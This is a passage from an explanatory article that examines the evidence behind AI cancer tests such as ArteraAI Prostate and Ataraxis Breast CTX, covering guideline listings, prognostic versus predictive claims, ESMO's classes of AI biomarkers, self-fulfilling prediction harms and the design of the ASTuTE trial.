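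Artera has since extended the laboratory test to men whose cancer has already spread. According to a brochure from Artera (2026), the report gives a man's estimated five-year risk of dying from prostate cancer, based on 542 men in STAMPEDE who all had hormone therapy plus abiraterone. The estimate is prognostic, and a doctor can't use it to tell how the man would do without abiraterone.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays for the laboratory test. MDedge's *CMS Okays Payment for Novel AI Prostate Test* describes the test as able to predict which men will benefit from hormone therapy. The decision reported in the article set a payment rate, which does not show that the prediction is right.

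### What the guidelines say

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, publishes guidelines that many oncologists and insurers follow. It listed the laboratory test in 2024, more than a year before the FDA authorised the software. Urology Times (2024) reported that the test was a category 2A recommendation, meaning that the panel agreed on it despite lower-level evidence. It also reported that the evidence was rated level IB on the scale of Simon, Paik and Hayes. ArteraAI said in its announcement that no other test was included for its predictive performance.

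Level I on that scale requires confirmation in a second trial. Several trials support the risk forecasts, so level IB is reasonable for them. One trial, RTOG 9408, supports the hormone therapy prediction, so that prediction would be level II, a difference that a single rating for the whole test does not show.

Doctors who explain the guidelines can add to the confusion between prognostic and predictive tests. Sayyid and Klaassen, in *NCCN 2024 Guidelines Endorse Novel Prostate Test for Precision Risk Stratification*, call the tool prognostic and also "a predictive model to predict for biochemical recurrence, distant metastases". They may mean that it predicts how much treatment improves those outcomes, but their words literally describe a prognostic test.

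UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026), a report from a consensus conference on advanced prostate cancer, confirms that the test is still in the 2026 NCCN guidelines. Daniel Spratt led the study behind the hormone therapy claim and praises the test on Artera's website. He is also the first author of the latest summary of the guideline panel's discussions (Spratt, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *NCCN Guidelines Insights*). The panel is large and his role doesn't make the listing wrong, but the guideline is not a fully independent check on the study.

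The other main US guideline comes from the American Urological Association and ASTRO, which amended it in 2026. Eastham, Auffenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer*, make 46 statements, none of which covers AI tests. They base hormone therapy on clinical risk group:

- Men with low-risk or favourable intermediate-risk cancer should not routinely have it with radiotherapy.
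- Men with unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer should be offered four to six months.
- Men with high-risk cancer should have 18 to 36 months.

A doctor who uses both this guideline and the Artera test can therefore get conflicting advice, because a man with favourable intermediate-risk cancer may test positive and one with unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer may test negative. The guideline has no rule for either case.

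In a section on future directions, however, Eastham and colleagues state that Artera's test predicts which patients benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. They list five trials in which the company developed and validated the test, but those trials were used for its prognostic model. They are stricter with gene tests such as Decipher, advising against routine use because no prospective trial has shown that these tests improve outcomes. Nobody has shown that Artera's test improves outcomes either.

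### The launch of Ataraxis Breast CTX

Ataraxis AI launched CTX on 30 March 2026 and described it as the first predictive AI test to estimate an individual patient's benefit from chemotherapy in breast cancer. The company said it had developed the test on more than 10,000 patients and that observational studies and randomised trials had independently validated it. The announcement does not name these studies or trials, and it gives no hazard ratio, interaction test or confidence interval.

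The paper with the cohort results came out some months later. Doctors who ordered the test at launch could not have judged the main claim from the announcement.

Ataraxis AI also describes CTX as "separating baseline prognosis from treatment effect". CTX is designed to do this, but the cohort results can't confirm that it does, because they may be confounded.

The company suggests that CTX can find patients who have a high risk of recurrence but are unlikely to gain much from chemotherapy. Of its claims, this one could do the most harm if wrong, because these patients have the most to lose from missing an effective treatment. The gene-test trials also provide little randomised evidence on such patients.

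The company mentions no review by the FDA or any other regulator. It sells CTX as a laboratory-developed test, as Artera does with its own test. Its laboratory has since gained accreditation from the College of American Pathologists and a California licence, which cover how the laboratory works, not whether CTX predicts benefit.

### How ESMO classifies AI biomarkers

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) issued basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in 2025. Fithian (2026), in *European Framework Aims to Provide Guidance on the Development, Clinical Applicability*, reports how Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at the Gustave Roussy Institute near Paris, explained them at a lung cancer congress. The requirements sort tests by what the AI does:

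| Class | What the AI does | Aldea's example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measures an established marker | Software that quantifies PD-L1 |
| B | Estimates an established marker indirectly | EAGLE, which estimates from an ordinary slide whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation |
| C, prognostic or predictive | Forecasts outcomes with a new marker | The TROP2 software for datopotamab deruxtecan |

Doctors then ask whether a test needs a prospective trial, what it should be compared with, how well it performs and whether the results hold in other hospitals. Aldea also wants developers to report calibration and doctors to use a test only in settings where it has been validated.

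The split within class C between prognostic and predictive claims matters most for choosing treatment. ArteraAI Prostate is claimed to be prognostic and CTX predictive. Artera's laboratory test is claimed to be both, so it needs evidence of accurate forecasts in new patients and of a treatment-by-test interaction.

A class B test cannot choose treatment better than the marker it imitates, and it may do worse. EAGLE can estimate whether a mutation is present but not its subtype, which doctors need to choose a drug. It is uncertain whether the Oncotype DX score predicts chemotherapy benefit, so it is also uncertain whether a model that estimates the score from a slide does.

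Aldea adds that validation is not enough, because an AI test can become less accurate as patients, scanners or treatments change. She calls for continuous monitoring after a test enters use. But monitoring can be misleading when doctors act on the test's results.

### How acting on a risk forecast can harm patients

Suppose a drug halves the risk of relapse in half of all tumours and does nothing in the others. A prognostic test separates 500 patients with a 40% risk from 500 with a 10% risk, but it doesn't identify which tumours respond to the drug. A doctor who treats only the high-risk group exposes 250 people to side effects for no benefit and withholds the drug from 250 low-risk people whose risk would have fallen from 10% to 5%. This may still be the best policy if no predictive test exists, but a doctor who believes the test is predictive will wrongly tell all the high-risk patients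 that the drug suits them.

A low-risk result can also mislead because the forecast applies to the treatment that the patients in the data received. In the study that the FDA reviewed, low-risk men who had radiotherapy had a 3.5% risk of metastasis, but some of them may have had hormone therapy too. If hormone therapy helped keep that figure low, men whose doctors omit it because of a good forecast would have a higher risk than forecast.

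Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients once doctors act on it and still appear to forecast well. In an invented example, everyone with a certain cancer takes a drug, and 40% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk patients relapse. Doctors conclude that the drug isn't working for the high-risk patients and stop giving it to them. But the drug was helping, and without it their relapse rate rises to 60%.

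| | High-risk patients who relapse | Low-risk patients who relapse | Relapses per 1,000 patients | AUROC of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the drug | 40% | 10% | 250 | 0.70 |
| High-risk patients go without | 60% | 10% | 350 | 0.77 |

The decision causes 100 more relapses, but the test separates the two groups better than before. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the test was improving.

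The opposite can happen when a test helps patients. Suppose that without treatment, 40% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk patients relapse, and the two groups are the same size. Doctors then give the high-risk patients a drug that cuts their risk to 10%. Relapses fall from 250 to 100 per 1,000, but the AUROC drops to 0.5, no better than guessing. If the developers retrained the model on these records, it would class everyone as low-risk, and doctors might stop giving the drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for making decisions, because its use has changed nothing.

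The same problem could affect ARC, a registry in which Ataraxis AI plans to link its tests' predictions to the outcomes of about 1,000 patients. If doctors follow CTX, nearly everyone with a high predicted benefit will have chemotherapy and few others will. The registry would then contain hardly any similar patients on different treatments, so it could not show whether the predicted benefits were real.

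### ASTuTE: measuring changed decisions

At the 2026 consensus conference, Jason Efstathiou, a radiation oncologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, listed four things to check in a test. A laboratory must be able to repeat the result, the result must forecast risk and identify who benefits more from a treatment, and using the test must improve decisions and outcomes. The Australian study ASTuTE addresses the fourth, but its main measure covers only decisions.

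*A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to enrol 800 men with intermediate-risk prostate cancer who are due to have radiotherapy. Each man and his doctor record whether they favour short-term hormone therapy, then see the ArteraAI Prostate Test result and record their decision again. The test's version stays fixed throughout. The trial has no control group, and its main outcome is the percentage of men whose decision changes.

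The researchers will analyse the changes with McNemar's test, which compares the number of men who switch from yes to no (b) with the number who switch from no to yes (c):

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A McNemar's statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a useless test could easily exceed that. Suppose 480 of the 800 men favour hormone therapy at first, and each decision is then made by coin toss. About 240 men would switch from yes to no and 160 from no to yes, so half of all decisions would change. The statistic would be 16, with a p-value below 0.0001. The study can show that doctors and patients trust the test enough to act on it, but not that they are right to do so.

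Wegener and colleagues will also use a national registry to look at quality of life and disease control after about five years. They expect disease control to stay high, but it probably would even if the test were wrong. According to their summary of RTOG 0815, 4.3% of men on radiotherapy alone had a distant metastasis by eight years, compared with 1.0% of those who also had hormone therapy. At those rates, if the test wrongly led 300 men to skip hormone therapy, about ten more would develop metastases, and about 96% would still have none. Without a control group, the study could not show that hormone therapy would have prevented those ten cases.

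The study's measure of disease control also includes a rise in PSA, but Artera trained the hormone therapy model on metastasis. Efstathiou warns that a model trained on one of these outcomes may not predict the other.

Two trials of the Decipher gene test, PREDICT-RT in high-risk cancer and GUIDANCE in unfavourable intermediate-risk cancer, should provide stronger evidence on outcomes. Investigators are testing whether less treatment is safe for men with low scores and whether more treatment is worthwhile for men with high scores. Because each trial compares different treatments in the two score groups, neither can show whether the same treatment works better in men with high scores than in men with low ones.
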